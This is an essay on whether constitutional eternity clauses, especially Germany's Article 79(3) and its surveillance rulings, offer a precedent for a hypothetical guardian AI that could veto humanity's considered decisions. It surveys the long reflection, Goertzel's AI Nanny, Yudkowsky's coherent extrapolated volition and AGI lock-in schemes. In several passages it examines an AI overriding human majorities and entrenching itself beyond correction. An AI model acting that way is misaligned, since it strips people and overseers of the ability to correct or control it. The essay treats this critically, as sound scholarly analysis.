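# Unamendable constitutional clauses as a precedent for an AI guardian's veto

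## What is a guardian AI's veto, and why compare it with a constitution?

A guardian AI is a hypothetical artificial intelligence, far more powerful than any human institution, whose task is to protect humanity while humanity works out what it values. Its veto is the power to stop people from carrying out a conclusion they have reached through long collective deliberation. Some constitutions limit collective decisions in a similar way through an eternity clause, a provision that the constitution declares closed to amendment. In some countries, judges strike down amendments that breach such a clause, so elected majorities cannot lawfully vote away the limits it sets. Whether this similarity is close enough to make eternity clauses a precedent for the guardian's veto is a hard question.

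### Reflection under guard

The idea of protecting a deliberation comes from philosophers who worry about catastrophe. Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice* (2020), discussed his three-stage plan for humanity in an interview with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. He thinks humanity should first get the risk of its own destruction low and falling, then spend a long time debating what is good, and only then act on the answer. The second stage, called the long reflection, would let humanity deliberate about its values before taking irreversible decisions. Ord puts safety first because people can avoid the worlds that are clearly among the worst without knowing which would be best, so they can leave the ultimate questions for later.

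Ord wrote of a long reflection lasting centuries or more, while the philosopher William MacAskill once suggested perhaps a million years, according to *Long reflection*, an entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill (2026) now treats the long reflection as one version of a broader idea he calls viatopia, a state of society from which humanity can steer towards an excellent future without yet knowing what that future looks like.

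A long reflection lasting centuries would need somebody to keep the peace. Felix Stocker observes in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* that removing the risk of nuclear war might take a world government, or a single power with a nuclear monopoly, and that creating either is the sort of decision the reflection would have to consider. An AI guardian is another candidate, but it would be a variant on Ord's proposal. Dai (2026), in *The Long (Self-)Correction*, complained that the long reflection seems to treat a shortage of thinking time as humanity's main problem. Ord replied in the discussion below the piece that he had envisaged the reflection as coming before superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans in every field), partly because humanity does not have to run the risk of building it.

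An older idea is closer to a guardian's veto. In 2012 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel asked, in *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, whether people might deliberately build a mildly superhuman AI with surveillance powers. It would hold back the Singularity, the runaway growth of machine intelligence, either forever or until humanity understood how to bring it about well. *Nanny AI*, by TerminalAwareness and Dixon-Luinenburg, notes that the delay would also give people time to reflect on their values. Goertzel's Nanny would hold back a technology, but a guardian with a veto could also hold back a considered decision about how to live.

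*AGI and Lock-in* (2023) gives the fullest account of how such an institution might stay true to its purpose. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. It argues that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up an institution run by AGI and gave it the means to defend itself, the institution could pursue a fixed set of values for at least millions of years. Digital error correction and copies in many places would keep the record of those values intact. For a high-stakes decision, the institution could start a fresh copy of the AI in its original state, brief it on the facts and ask for its verdict. If this worked, a guardian AI would judge a vote in its hundredth year by the values it had on its first day. The argument is about whether this is feasible, not whether it is likely. It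 is also stronger on storing values than on keeping an AI's motives steady, because nobody can list every possible source of drift.

### The dilemma

Suppose the reflection reaches a conclusion and people vote to act on it, but the guardian judges that the decision breaks the rule its makers gave it and blocks the decision. This is an absolute veto, which is permanent. A suspensive veto would only delay the decision or send it back for another vote.

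The makers had reason to want such a power, because a reflection can go wrong. Dai lists several human failings, including weakness at philosophy, overconfidence in their philosophical ability, and openness to manipulation by plausible arguments. In the exchange with Ord, he adds that a reflecting humanity might drift to a wrong destination that it cannot leave, or might stop too early out of collective overconfidence. Another participant in the discussion of *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that the order in which people learn things matters, because everything they learn frames what they learn afterwards, so slight variants of the same process could end in bitter disagreement. A guardian that never refuses can still protect humanity from wars and plagues, but not from a reflection that goes wrong through its own reasoning.

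Refusing has a different drawback. The guardian's rule comes from people who lived before the reflection and had not heard its arguments, so every refusal puts their values above humanity's considered judgment. In a footnote, the participant who raised the point about the order of learning proposed tying the future to the values of 2026, because if nearly everyone came to hold values that the people of 2026 would hate, a totalising ideology had probably taken over society. The participant conceded in the same footnote that if earlier civilisations had done the same, they would have fixed the worship of God and the obedience of wives to their husbands. That would have been lock-in, an event after which an important feature of the long-run future can hardly change.

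*AGI and Lock-in* raises the possibility of enshrining some basic human rights for a very long time. It also suggests that an institution might be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection, and that people unsure of their own values might protect the conditions for deliberation while leaving its results open. These two aims conflict if deliberation ends in a decision to abolish one of the enshrined rights. A guardian AI's veto would block that decision and keep the right in place.

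Letting a guardian AI's values change would tie it less closely to the values of its makers' era. Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that humanity should hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that weigh moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result, and that this would be much better than locking in current values. Such a guardian might come to approve what its makers would have refused. But people who reflected and disagreed with the AI would still be overruled, so the conflict between guardian and majority would remain.

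### Ordinary law, constitutions and the power to change them

Lawyers have long worked on a smaller version of this conflict, and their vocabulary is useful. A legislature makes ordinary law by a simple majority, more than half of the votes, and a later legislature can repeal it the same way. Constitutional law sets up the legislature and the courts and defines what they may do. Most countries make it harder to change than ordinary law.

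Entrenchment means making a rule harder to change than ordinary law, or even legally impossible to change. In New Zealand, for example, the rules on the voting age and the secret ballot can change only with the support of three-quarters of all members of the House of Representatives or a majority in a referendum. The section that imposes this requirement is not itself entrenched, so a simple majority could repeal that section and then the rules. An amendment to the Australian constitution needs a majority of voters nationwide and a majority of voters in most of the states. In Canada, a change to the position of the monarchy requires the consent of every province.

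Eternity clauses, of which Germany's Article 79(3) is the best known, are at the far end of this scale. France's constitution forbids any amendment to the republican form of government. Brazil's legislature may not even consider an amendment aimed at abolishing the federation, the secret and periodic vote, the separation of powers, or individual rights. Such clauses do not always protect a freedom. Morocco's constitution protects the role of the king, and until 1808 the United States Constitution barred any amendment that would let Congress ban the import of slaves.

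A clause of this sort limits the amending power, which is the authority a constitution creates to change its own text by a set procedure. Legal theorists distinguish it from constituent power, which is a people's authority to make a new constitution and does not come from the old one. French voters exercised constituent power in October 1945, when they chose to have a newly elected assembly write a constitution instead of returning to the Third Republic's. The distinction matters for eternity clauses because, on the usual account, a people that cannot lawfully amend a provision may still replace the whole constitution.

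Someone must also decide when a breach has occurred. Judicial review is the power of courts to strike down laws that breach the constitution. American courts use it against ordinary statutes, and courts in Germany, India and the Czech Republic also claim it over constitutional amendments. Where no court can strike down amendments, an eternity clause depends on politicians choosing to obey it.

### Three comparisons in one

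Calling a guardian AI "constitutional" can mean several things, and people can easily mistake a defense of one for a defense of the rest.

The guardian may resemble an unamendable constitutional clause, in that no later vote can alter its rule. The issue is whether one generation may make a rule that the next cannot change. The rule's content hardly matters here, because a foolish rule would be just as closed to amendment as a wise one.

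If the guardian is treated as the holder of a list of rights, the content of that list matters. Its makers would have given it a list of things that nobody may do to anybody, such as killing, enslaving or silencing them. The argument is then about which protections belong on the list, whom they cover and who had the standing to choose them. Brazil's and Morocco's closed lists have a similar form, but a person could easily admire one and object to the other.

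The guardian also resembles a court, because it must decide how its list applies to each case. Brazil's clause, for example, covers amendments "aimed at abolishing" individual rights, and honest judges may disagree about whether an amendment that only narrows a right has that aim. The guardian would constantly face such cases in circumstances its makers had not foreseen, and it could misread even an excellent list. Someone who thinks the protection of human dignity should be unamendable may therefore still doubt that an AI should have the final say on what dignity requires.

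In a constitutional state, an assembly writes the constitution, judges interpret it, and officials whom the judges do not command carry out the rulings. The guardian AI would both interpret and enforce its rule.

### Two cases

Two invented cases make it easier to test each comparison. They are illustrations only, and no published proposal stands behind them.

In **Case A**, humanity deliberates for a century under the guardian's protection, and then 80% of people vote to design all their descendants so that they cannot dissent. The majority believes that disagreement caused most of the misery in history and that it would be kind to spare the next generation from it. The other 20% object. If the decision goes ahead, the descendants will be unable to reconsider it.

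In **Case B**, the same majority, after the same century of deliberation, adopts a practice that the guardian's makers would have thought monstrous but that better-informed people have good reason to endorse. The practice has to stay unnamed, because one that today's readers found plainly acceptable would not shock makers from their own time. Heart transplants are a similar example from the past. A physician in 1600 who heard that surgeons would one day take the beating heart out of one person's body and sew it into another's would probably have thought of murder, because he knew nothing of brain death or consenting donors.

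The guardian's rule forbids both decisions. The votes are counted honestly each time, and the guardian reads its rule correctly, so it blocks both. Ordinary entrenchment, which requires a two-thirds or three-quarters majority, would have let both decisions through, since each had 80% support. Stopping them would take a threshold above 80%, such as nine-tenths or unanimity, or a rule that no vote can change.

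Both cases closely resemble thought experiments in Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a reference page on Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI do what humanity would want if it knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together. In one, 90% of humanity, even after this idealised reflection, would endorse a world in which they had rights but could create artificial people and hurt them. In another, ancient Greeks build an AI on Yudkowsky's plan and are horrified that the future it would bring about has no glorious deaths in combat.

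## What have writers on AI said about rights that humanity could not vote away?

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) tried to design an AI that would carry out humanity's wishes instead of its programmers'. Its first program would predict what people would want if they were wiser and better informed, and then replace itself with whatever those extrapolated wishes called for, which could be another AI, a legislature or a constitution. Because he wanted nothing in the first program to be permanent, he had to ask whether even this wiser majority might take away something that no majority should be able to take.

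### A veto for the past

One safeguard would let the programmers look at the predicted future before the AI acts, and stop the AI if they dislike what they see. Yudkowsky asked whether the past should have such a veto, and imagined Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, while others would be horrified that federal law had decided the matter for every state instead of letting the whites in each state vote on it. But most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage, and might wonder whether abolition was a good idea if it led to that.

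He concluded that something in humanity's future is certain to horrify people alive today, however well things go, because moral progress leads people to accept things their ancestors could not. The makers' reaction in Case B is this kind of horror. An American in 1800 with an absolute veto would have used it against interracial marriage, sure that this protected decency.

The example is limited because modern readers already approve of the change they are asked to judge. Someone in 1900 who foresaw the death camps of the 1940s would also have been horrified, and rightly, so a guardian's makers cannot tell from horror alone whether they are looking at Case A or Case B.

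### Why Yudkowsky left out a bill of rights

Yudkowsky refused to write a bill of rights into the first program, though a list of rights might seem safer than a general veto because it would block only a few named things. One of his readers, Christian Rovner, was uneasy about a passage in which 80% of humanity votes to disenfranchise the other 20%, or to make sure that they too grow up selfish. The passage is close to Case A, including the percentage, and Yudkowsky kept to his refusal even though he agreed that his design did not rule out such a vote.

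His main reason was that someone would have to write the list of rights. He argued that an AI cannot discover inalienable rights by examining the world, because they are recorded only in the minds of the people who believe in them. Whoever writes the list therefore gives their own moral convictions power over everyone who does not share them. He regarded that as a way of taking over the world, even when the convictions are good.

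He tested this view by imagining that members of al-Qaeda were building a superintelligence and sincerely feared making a moral mistake. He would advise them not to build in their own commandments, and they would give him the same advice, so he thought he should follow it himself. The argument is most persuasive to people who are unsure of their values. Someone who is certain that torture is wrong may think it a mistake to give up a sound protection against it in exchange for imaginary terrorists giving up a mistaken commandment.

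Yudkowsky also said that if he dared to write down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. His figure was a guess, but it helps to show how quickly the risk of a mistake grows with the length of a list. If each right independently had a 30% chance of being mistaken, the chance of a list having no mistakes would be 70% for one right, about 34% for three (0.7³), and only about 3% for ten (0.7¹⁰). A guardian with an absolute veto would go on enforcing a mistaken right that a legislature could otherwise repeal.

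He also objected that a list leaves out too much. People care about hundreds of things, and an AI devoted to ten of them might keep everybody from harm by taking away their liberty. This is a stronger objection to an AI whose whole purpose comes from the list than to a guardian that uses the list only to forbid things and leaves people to pursue everything else they care about.

His reason for starting with collective decisions also counts against entrenchment. He argued that humanity could later decide collectively to give every person a protected sphere, but a system that began with separate protected spheres would have no way to vote for a return to collective decisions. On this reasoning, people in doubt should start with the arrangement they can leave. But a collective vote can also be irreversible. The 80% in Case A make their choice irreversible by designing descendants who cannot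 dissent, and a bill of rights might have kept it reversible.

Yudkowsky kept rights out of the starting AI's program but guessed that whatever replaced it would have a bill of rights. He thought humanity's extrapolated will might impose that bill on every later system "forever, even if we change our minds later". The majority would then complain, he added, that he should never have left those rights to a vote. Such a bill would in effect be an unamendable clause, though Yudkowsky does not make that comparison. The permanence is his own addition, since the American Bill of Rights can be amended.

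In constitutional terms, he would give constituent power to humanity, not to the programmers. But humanity would exercise that power only through an AI's forecast of what people would want. No living person would vote on the permanent rights, and the forecast would bind everyone who came later. If those people had learned something that the forecast missed, they would be like the Americans of 2000 under the veto of 1800.

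### Off switches and steering wheels

Yudkowsky considered one human check on the AI's predictions. The programmers might appoint a Last Judge, someone tolerant and broad-minded, to look at the predicted outcome and either approve it or shut the AI down. The Last Judge could not ask for a different outcome. "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not," he wrote. He reasoned that someone who can redirect the AI has taken over the world, while someone who can only refuse leaves humanity no worse off than before.

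Repeated refusals blur the difference between rejecting a future and choosing one. If the Last Judge rejects two designs and accepts the programmers' third, it has in effect picked one future out of three. Yudkowsky would allow the programmers at least three tries, which he counted as 1.6 bits of influence over the future (log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58). Going through sixteen designs in search of a good one would give four bits, and he thought people should be extremely reluctant to do it. A guardian that sits for centuries could refuse far more often, and if it kept blocking humanity's conclusions until it reached one it allowed, it would be steering humanity without making a proposal.

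His point that a refusal leaves humanity no worse off also depends on timing. The Last Judge acts before the AI starts, so a refusal keeps things as they were. But in Case B, the guardian's refusal would permanently deprive people of something they have good reason to want.

A Last Judge could also be wrong. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, the predicted future lets infants develop according to their own wishes, so they never become ordinary humans. The judge must weigh their parents' grief against learned philosophical justifications. Yudkowsky did not expect that future, but he doubted he could answer ten such questions without a mistake. He was also unsure whether a safe design would need a Last Judge at all.

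The Last Judge's veto lets a human stop the AI and lapses once the AI has started for good, whereas a guardian's veto lets the AI stop humans and does not lapse. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* also describes some cases in which the AI would refuse humans. Yudkowsky suggested that the AI should need less agreement among people's extrapolated wishes to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake for reasons that nobody today could understand, that would be no reason to fill people's lives with it, but it would be a good reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have. He also thought that an AI might properly decline to help with some things even if humanity coherently wanted them.

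The cheesecake refusals differ from a guardian's because they rest on what people themselves would come to regret, while a guardian applies a rule from its makers. Yudkowsky also expected that as people became wiser, their votes would come to match what they wanted on reflection, until a direct vote could settle things. His AI would therefore have less reason to refuse over time, while a guardian with a fixed rule would have just as much. Later in the paper, he came to doubt even this milder arrangement. He moved the rules about how much agreement the AI needed out of the core of the design because he thought they would make it too hard for humanity to leave the programmers' first solution behind.

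### How an AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely

Yudkowsky did not explain how a permanent bill of rights would survive people who wanted to be rid of it. William MacAskill takes up that problem in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), which builds on *AGI and Lock-in*. He imagines a dominant power, such as a world government or an alliance, that wants to fix a constitution indefinitely. It could proceed as follows:

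1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have the enforcement of that constitution as its goal.
2. It gives the AGI the means of enforcement. The AGI might run the country itself. Alternatively, the dominant power might build all police and military AIs and robots to obey the constitution, to stop anyone from building disloyal ones, and to consult the AGI when the constitution is unclear.
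3. It stores copies of the AGI's neural weights, the numbers that determine how the trained system behaves, in several places.
4. As the AIs that do the daily work learn and change, it reloads the original AGI to check that they still hold to their original goals.

MacAskill compares the reloading with calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, two framers of the United States Constitution, instead of leaving the Supreme Court to interpret what they wrote. In a summary of the paper, Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he adds that the ghosts' views would be decisive. This explicit comparison with constitutional law concerns interpretation, and he does not discuss unamendable clauses. The AGI would enforce whatever constitution it had, which could include a procedure for changing it. Its founders would still have to choose which clauses,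 if any, to make unamendable.

The choice of Madison's and Hamilton's ghosts is awkward for anyone who hopes that such a court would be wise. Both men lived in the America of 1800, which Yudkowsky imagined recoiling from interracial marriage. Until someone briefed them, they would lack the two centuries of experience that judges today bring to the framers' text.

A stored mind does have one clear advantage over a written text, in that people can ask it about cases the text doesn't cover. The Bible's writers did not record enough of their views for us to work out what they would have thought of a technology they had never heard of. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, suggests that an AI could spend a long time with an institution's founders, going through borderline cases until it understood what they meant.

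Keeping that mind free of copying errors would take little extra computation. If several machines perform every step and the majority answer goes forward, the chance of an error at any one step falls exponentially with the number of machines. To keep the overall risk constant over a computation of *w* steps, the number of machines therefore needs to grow only in proportion to log *w*, and the total work in proportion to *w* log *w*.

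Applying the founders' values to a changed world is harder. A fresh copy of the original AI cannot judge a vote in the guardian's second century until it has learned a lot, and what it learns may change its values. *AGI and Lock-in* lists three signs of such a change. The informed copy may want something that plainly contradicts the original values. A less informed copy, given a faithful summary of the new reasoning, may object that it breaks a rule that was never meant to be broken. Or the verdict may depend on the order in which the copy heard the arguments. To catch these problems, the institution could brief many copies in different ways, let them debate, and have the less informed copies question the better informed.

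These checks would sometimes mistake learning for drift. Suppose a guardian's makers had shared the 1600 physician's horror at heart transplants. A copy that had learned about brain death and consenting donors might approve of the operation, while one that had heard only a summary might call it murder. According to Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, whether such a change counts as drift depends on the goal the founders chose.

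If the copies could not agree, a cautious institution could pick a non-catastrophic option and keep its AIs away from the argument that had divided them. In the extreme, it could halt all philosophical inquiry, and then even an incoherent set of values might last. A guardian of a long reflection could hardly avoid such arguments, since the reflection consists of them. Following them might make it drift from its rule, but if it ignored them, it would have to judge humanity's conclusions without understanding how humanity reached them.

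The scheme also assumes that people can build AIs that reliably pursue the goals their makers intended, which nobody yet knows how to do. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect that solving a simpler version of this problem would be enough, because a dominant institution could use AIs no cleverer than humans, take as long as it liked to inspect them, and tolerate small mistakes. For example, a system that prevents the use of weapons of mass destruction need not treat every borderline case as its makers would have. This is less reassuring for a rule that protects something like human dignity, because most serious disputes about dignity are borderline cases.

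### The lock-in paradox

Fear of lock-in would seem to be a strong reason to oppose such an institution, but it may also be a reason to support one. MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) argues for leaving choices to later generations, who will probably have more insight. Stein's review of the book, *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, highlights its image of molten glass, which people should keep fluid instead of letting it set in the shape of their own values. But MacAskill also describes a lock-in paradox, in which people may have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. *AGI and Lock-in* similarly argues that some stability may be necessary to keep bad values from ever being locked in.

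If a society leaves every question open, including whether to close the others, a dictator or a majority like the one in Case A can close them for good. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) quotes a passage in which MacAskill says that if lock-in is coming either way, people should push towards values that are open-minded and "morally exploratory". The review complains that conscience does not rank high among his concerns. That matters to dissenters like the 20% in Case A, because a society can collectively explore moral ideas while giving little protection to the people who disagree with it.

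The paradox supports a guardian with very few grounds for a veto. Its only rule might be that no decision may take away people's ability to reconsider. The guardian would then block Case A, but would allow Case B as long as people remained free to give up the new practice.

Even a rule this short would be hard to apply. Many large decisions, such as settling another planet or letting a language die out, close off some options, and the guardian would have to decide how much loss of options is too much. MacAskill gives a further reason for caution in *Persistent Path-Dependence*, where he describes a government that secures its power for ten years, uses those ten years to secure the next twenty, and uses those twenty to secure the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and warns that a world that committed only to minimal moral norms could move from there to a much fuller lock-in.

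### A guardian with a term of office

Another answer to the fear of lock-in is to make the guardian temporary. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) gave his protective AI a mandate to cede control of the world within 200 years, a number he called somewhat arbitrary. He called it a nanny because a nanny watches over children while they grow up and then goes away. The Nanny would be roughly as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, control a huge force of robots, and have a strong inhibition against changing its own goals.

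The handover is less reassuring than it sounds because the Nanny would cede control to a more intelligent AI, not directly to people. It would also have to prevent any technology that threatened its ability to carry out its goals, and a more intelligent AI is an obvious example. Goertzel hoped humanity would use the 200 years to work out how to create a good successor. He admitted he had no idea what would happen afterwards, and said this was the whole point.

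Goertzel's design gives the majority more power than a guardian with an absolute veto would. The Nanny would be strongly inhibited from taking any action whose result a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it in advance. If blocking a vote counts as an action, this would discourage the Nanny from blocking either Case A or Case B, because 80% of people would presumably oppose the refusal. It could protect humanity from a reckless minority but could do little to stop a settled majority. Goertzel also wanted it to listen to thoughtful people who believed that it had misinterpreted its goals, though he conceded that it might misinterpret this instruction too.

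The case for the Nanny depends on it being much easier to build than an AI that could safely bring about the Singularity. According to TerminalAwareness and Dixon-Luinenburg, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon disputed this, arguing that programming a safe Nanny would mean solving most, if not all, of the same problems. If Muehlhauser and Salamon are right, people would have to solve those problems before they had the extra time that Goertzel wanted the Nanny to provide.

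### Constitutions for AI systems today

In AI, a "constitution" can now mean a document used to train a model. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, called constitutional AI. Developers write down principles in plain language, train a model on answers revised to fit them, and then train it further with feedback based on the same document.

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models. It contains some fixed prohibitions, which Claude should observe whatever anybody tells it. These resemble unamendable clauses to a user, since no request can change them. But Anthropic can rewrite them and train later models on the new version, so for the company they are more like ordinary law. They also restrict what Claude itself may do, rather than give it power to block a decision that humanity has made.

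In *The Enlightened Absolutists*, an essay republished in part by the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), Andy Hall judges AI constitutions by what political economists have learned about checking power. He separates the danger that an AI becomes a dictator from the danger that human dictators use AI as a tool. He reads Claude's constitution as a response to the first danger, and argues that both are problems of unchecked power. Anthropic's ability to rewrite the constitution's prohibitions is a check on Claude, but somebody else would have to check Anthropic. The makers of a guardian AI would face the same choice. If they could rewrite its rule, they would hold the power that people feared in the guardian, and if they could not, nobody would check the guardian.

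Beltoft and colleagues come closer to an unamendable clause. Using Denmark as their example, they propose that a country develop a constitution for its national AI model through repeated public revision. Following the legal scholar Lawrence Solum, they contrast originalists, who hold that a constitution keeps the meaning it had at its adoption, with living constitutionalists, who think constitutional law must respond to changing circumstances and values. Their own design combines the two by keeping commitments grounded in human rights and democratic values relatively fixed while letting people revise the rest. Where people still disagreed after deliberating, the document would include the minority's wording beside the majority's, much as constitutional courts publish dissenting opinions that a later majority may adopt.

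Beltoft and colleagues tested the process in a computer simulation with 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50. Half the committee members are developers, whom the simulation assumes to be honest. Citizens propose provisions, some of them harmful, and the committee votes on each one. About one in five of the provisions it settles becomes "core", and after that nobody in the simulation can review or contest it. When bad citizens tried to add harmful provisions, these made up no more than a tenth of the document in at least 95% of runs, as long as bad citizens were no more than 55% of the population. With developers in three-quarters of the seats, the process withstood any share of bad citizens, but the researchers acknowledge that this arrangement reduces citizens' real power.

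The core provisions work like eternity clauses, but the simulation provides little evidence on whether closing them to amendment is wise. It picks them at random from the settled provisions, so a harmful provision that gets through is as likely as a good one to become permanent. It also labels each provision harmful or harmless when somebody proposes it, and neither that label nor the committee's skill at recognising harm ever changes. This leaves out Case B, where later people know more than those who wrote the rule. Beltoft and colleagues note that in practice people might still review core provisions, at least for their phrasing.

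They also acknowledge that, like any founder, whoever designs the procedure decides who takes part and how to resolve disagreements before anybody has authorised them to. In their proposal, later rounds of revision can partly make up for this. A guardian's makers would have the same problem, and an absolute veto would prevent later generations from revising the makers' choices.

Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever*, doubt that the far future calls for radically new institutions. They argue that markets and democratic government, suitably adapted, are the best means of managing it. By democratic government they mean both elections and structural limits such as the separation of powers, and they treat individual rights as defining the details of how these institutions work. They cite as a warning Karl Marx, who identified real dangers in early industrial capitalism but did not foresee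 how liberal societies would respond, for instance with the welfare state. They think writers on the long-term future underestimate liberal institutions in a similar way. They call the long reflection "faint-heartedly liberal" because it sounds liberal in the abstract but risks becoming illiberal when someone tries to carry it out.

Goldstein and Salib argue that one advantage of democracy is that it corrects errors in policy. They rely on elections and the separation of powers for that correction, and a guardian that interprets its own rule, enforces it and never leaves office would have neither. A defender of the guardian could reply that some liberal democracies also put certain matters beyond any vote, as Germany has since 1949.

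## How does Germany's unamendable clause work?

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, dates from May 1949. Its drafters avoided the word "constitution" because they meant the text to serve West Germany only until the country reunited. Under Article 79 of the *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany* (official translation), an amendment must expressly change or add to the text, with an exception for certain treaties. It also needs the support of two-thirds of the members of the Bundestag, the elected parliament, and two-thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, which represents the governments of Germany's federal states, the Länder. Because the rule counts all members, abstaining has the same effect as voting no. An amendment currently needs 420 of 630 votes in the Bundestag and 46 of 69 in the Bundesrat. It does not go to a referendum.

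Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law, the eternity clause, rules out any amendment that affects the division of the country into Länder, their participation "on principle" in making federal law, or "the principles laid down in Articles 1 and 20".

### What the clause protects

The clause guarantees that Germany will have Länder, but not that any particular one will survive. Three Länder merged in 1952 to form Baden-Württemberg. The Länder must also keep some share in federal lawmaking, though the Bundesrat could take a different form. Article 1 makes human dignity inviolable, acknowledges human rights, and binds every branch of the state to the basic rights in the articles that follow. Article 20 makes Germany a democratic and social federal state in which all authority comes from the people and the law binds the government.

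The clause protects the principles of Articles 1 and 20, but people often misread this as "Articles 1 to 20" and so believe it protects every basic right. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2004) held that an amendment may limit or even abolish basic rights as long as those principles remain intact. Article 19 forbids ordinary statutes to touch the essential content of any basic right, but it does not bind constitutional amendments. According to the German text in HRR-Strafrecht, the only test for an amendment that restricts a basic right is whether it harms the part of that right that belongs to human dignity.

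Germany's asylum amendment shows how much this test allows. The 1949 Basic Law gave people persecuted on political grounds a right to asylum. In 1993, Parliament amended it to deny that right to anyone who entered from a country that counted as safe, which included every country bordering Germany. The Court upheld the amendment in 1996.

Yudkowsky's objections to a bill of rights apply less to a list this short, but a phrase as broad as "human dignity" leaves a lot for judges to decide.

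### Weimar and its lessons

Explanations of the clause usually begin with the Weimar Republic, the German democracy founded in 1919. Its constitution could be amended by two-thirds majorities, and leading commentators, including Gerhard Anschütz, taught that these majorities could change anything. Carl Schmitt, a legal theorist who joined the Nazi Party in 1933 and defended its new order, objected in 1928 that the power to amend a constitution could not include a power to destroy it. The Weimar parliament, the Reichstag, also passed laws that departed from the constitution without changing its text, which is why Article 79 now requires amendments to change the text expressly.

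On 23 March 1933, the Reichstag passed the Enabling Act by 444 votes to 94. It let Hitler's government make laws on its own, including laws that departed from the constitution. In a simplified account, German democracy abolished itself by lawful amendment, and the Basic Law closed that loophole in 1949.

Historians object to this version on several grounds. Karl Dietrich Bracher, who wrote a standard account of the republic's collapse, traced the breakdown of parliamentary government to 1930, when chancellors began to rely on presidential emergency decrees. Another such decree, issued after the Reichstag fire in February 1933, suspended basic freedoms without amending the constitution. The vote in March was hardly free. The regime had arrested the Communist deputies or driven them into hiding, and Nazi paramilitaries stood in the hall.

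The Enabling Act itself barred the government from passing laws that affected the institutions of the Reichstag and the Reichsrat (the chamber of the Länder) or reduced the president's powers. The government abolished the Reichsrat anyway in February 1934, and Hitler took over the presidency that August. An eternity clause probably wouldn't have stopped them either, since nobody was left to enforce it.

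The clause protects the Länder partly because the Western occupying powers had asked for a federal constitution. Members of the Parliamentary Council, which drafted the Basic Law, recognised that no clause could stop a revolution, but they hoped to deny a future dictatorship the appearance of legality. The clause is therefore better suited to resisting slow erosion of the constitution in a state whose courts still work than to stopping a seizure of power. A guardian AI with its own means of enforcement would not have this weakness.

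### The wiretapping judgment of 1970

The Court's first major test of the clause concerned secret surveillance. After the occupation of West Germany ended in 1955, the United States, Britain and France kept certain rights to monitor mail and telephones there, as the European Court of Human Rights recounted in *Klass and Others v. Germany* (1978). In 1968, Parliament amended Article 10, which protects private communications, to replace those rights with German law. When surveillance served to protect the state or its democratic order, the amendment allowed laws under which the people being monitored would never be told. Such laws could also have a body appointed by Parliament review the surveillance in place of the courts.

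The state government of Hesse and several judges and lawyers from Mannheim challenged the amendment. Hesse argued that it violated human dignity, the rule of law and the separation of powers. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the amendment by five votes to three in its wiretapping judgment (1970).

The majority treated the eternity clause as an exception that judges should read narrowly, so that amendments could still modify even basic principles from within the system. It also held that the state violates dignity only when its treatment of a person shows contempt for that person's worth. The amendment survived because the majority read it more narrowly than its wording suggested, requiring officials to tell people about the surveillance once doing so could no longer defeat its purpose. According to *Klass and Others v. Germany*, the Court struck down a provision of the surveillance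 statute because it ruled out telling people even then.

Geller, von Schlabrendorff and Rupp (1970) objected to this method in their *Dissenting Opinion on the Judgment of 15 December 1970*. They argued that judges may choose the reading of a statute that best fits the constitution, but cannot use this technique to decide whether an amendment is valid. Judges must first work out what the amendment means from its words, context and purpose, then test that meaning against the eternity clause. The words plainly allowed the state never to tell people it had monitored them, so the dissenters considered the amendment void. According to the German weekly Jungle World, they were the first judges to use a new right to publish a dissent.

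### Listening devices in homes

The same disagreement arose again in 2004, over a 1998 amendment to Article 13, which protects the home. Three parliamentary groups had proposed the amendment, and it had won two-thirds majorities in both chambers. It allowed investigators to bug a home where someone suspected of a particularly serious crime was presumably present. They could do so only as a last resort and for a limited time, and normally needed a warrant from three judges.

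In the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 3 March 2004*, the majority held that human dignity protects a core of private life, including intimate feelings and confidences, that the state may not invade, however serious the crime. Judges may not weigh this core against the interest in catching criminals. The amendment did not mention the core, but the majority reasoned that an amendment need not repeat every constitutional rule that still applies. It therefore read the amendment together with Article 1 as authorising only statutes that respected the core, and the Court upheld the amendment.

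The Court upheld the amendment but found much of the statute implementing it unconstitutional, and gave Parliament until 30 June 2005 to fix it. Investigators may not listen when a suspect is alone or with close family or friends, unless there are specific signs that the conversation will bear directly on a crime. If they accidentally overhear something from the protected core, they must stop listening and delete the recording.

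Two of the eight judges, Jaeger and Hohmann-Dennhardt, thought the amendment itself was void. They pointed out that nobody can tell whether a conversation behind closed doors is intimate without listening to it, and by then the intrusion has already happened. They also repeated the 1970 argument that judges must take an amendment literally instead of rewriting it to make it acceptable. They urged a strict reading "not to resist the beginnings, but to resist a bitter ending", and said the eternity clause should prevent the gradual erosion of the constitution's foundations.

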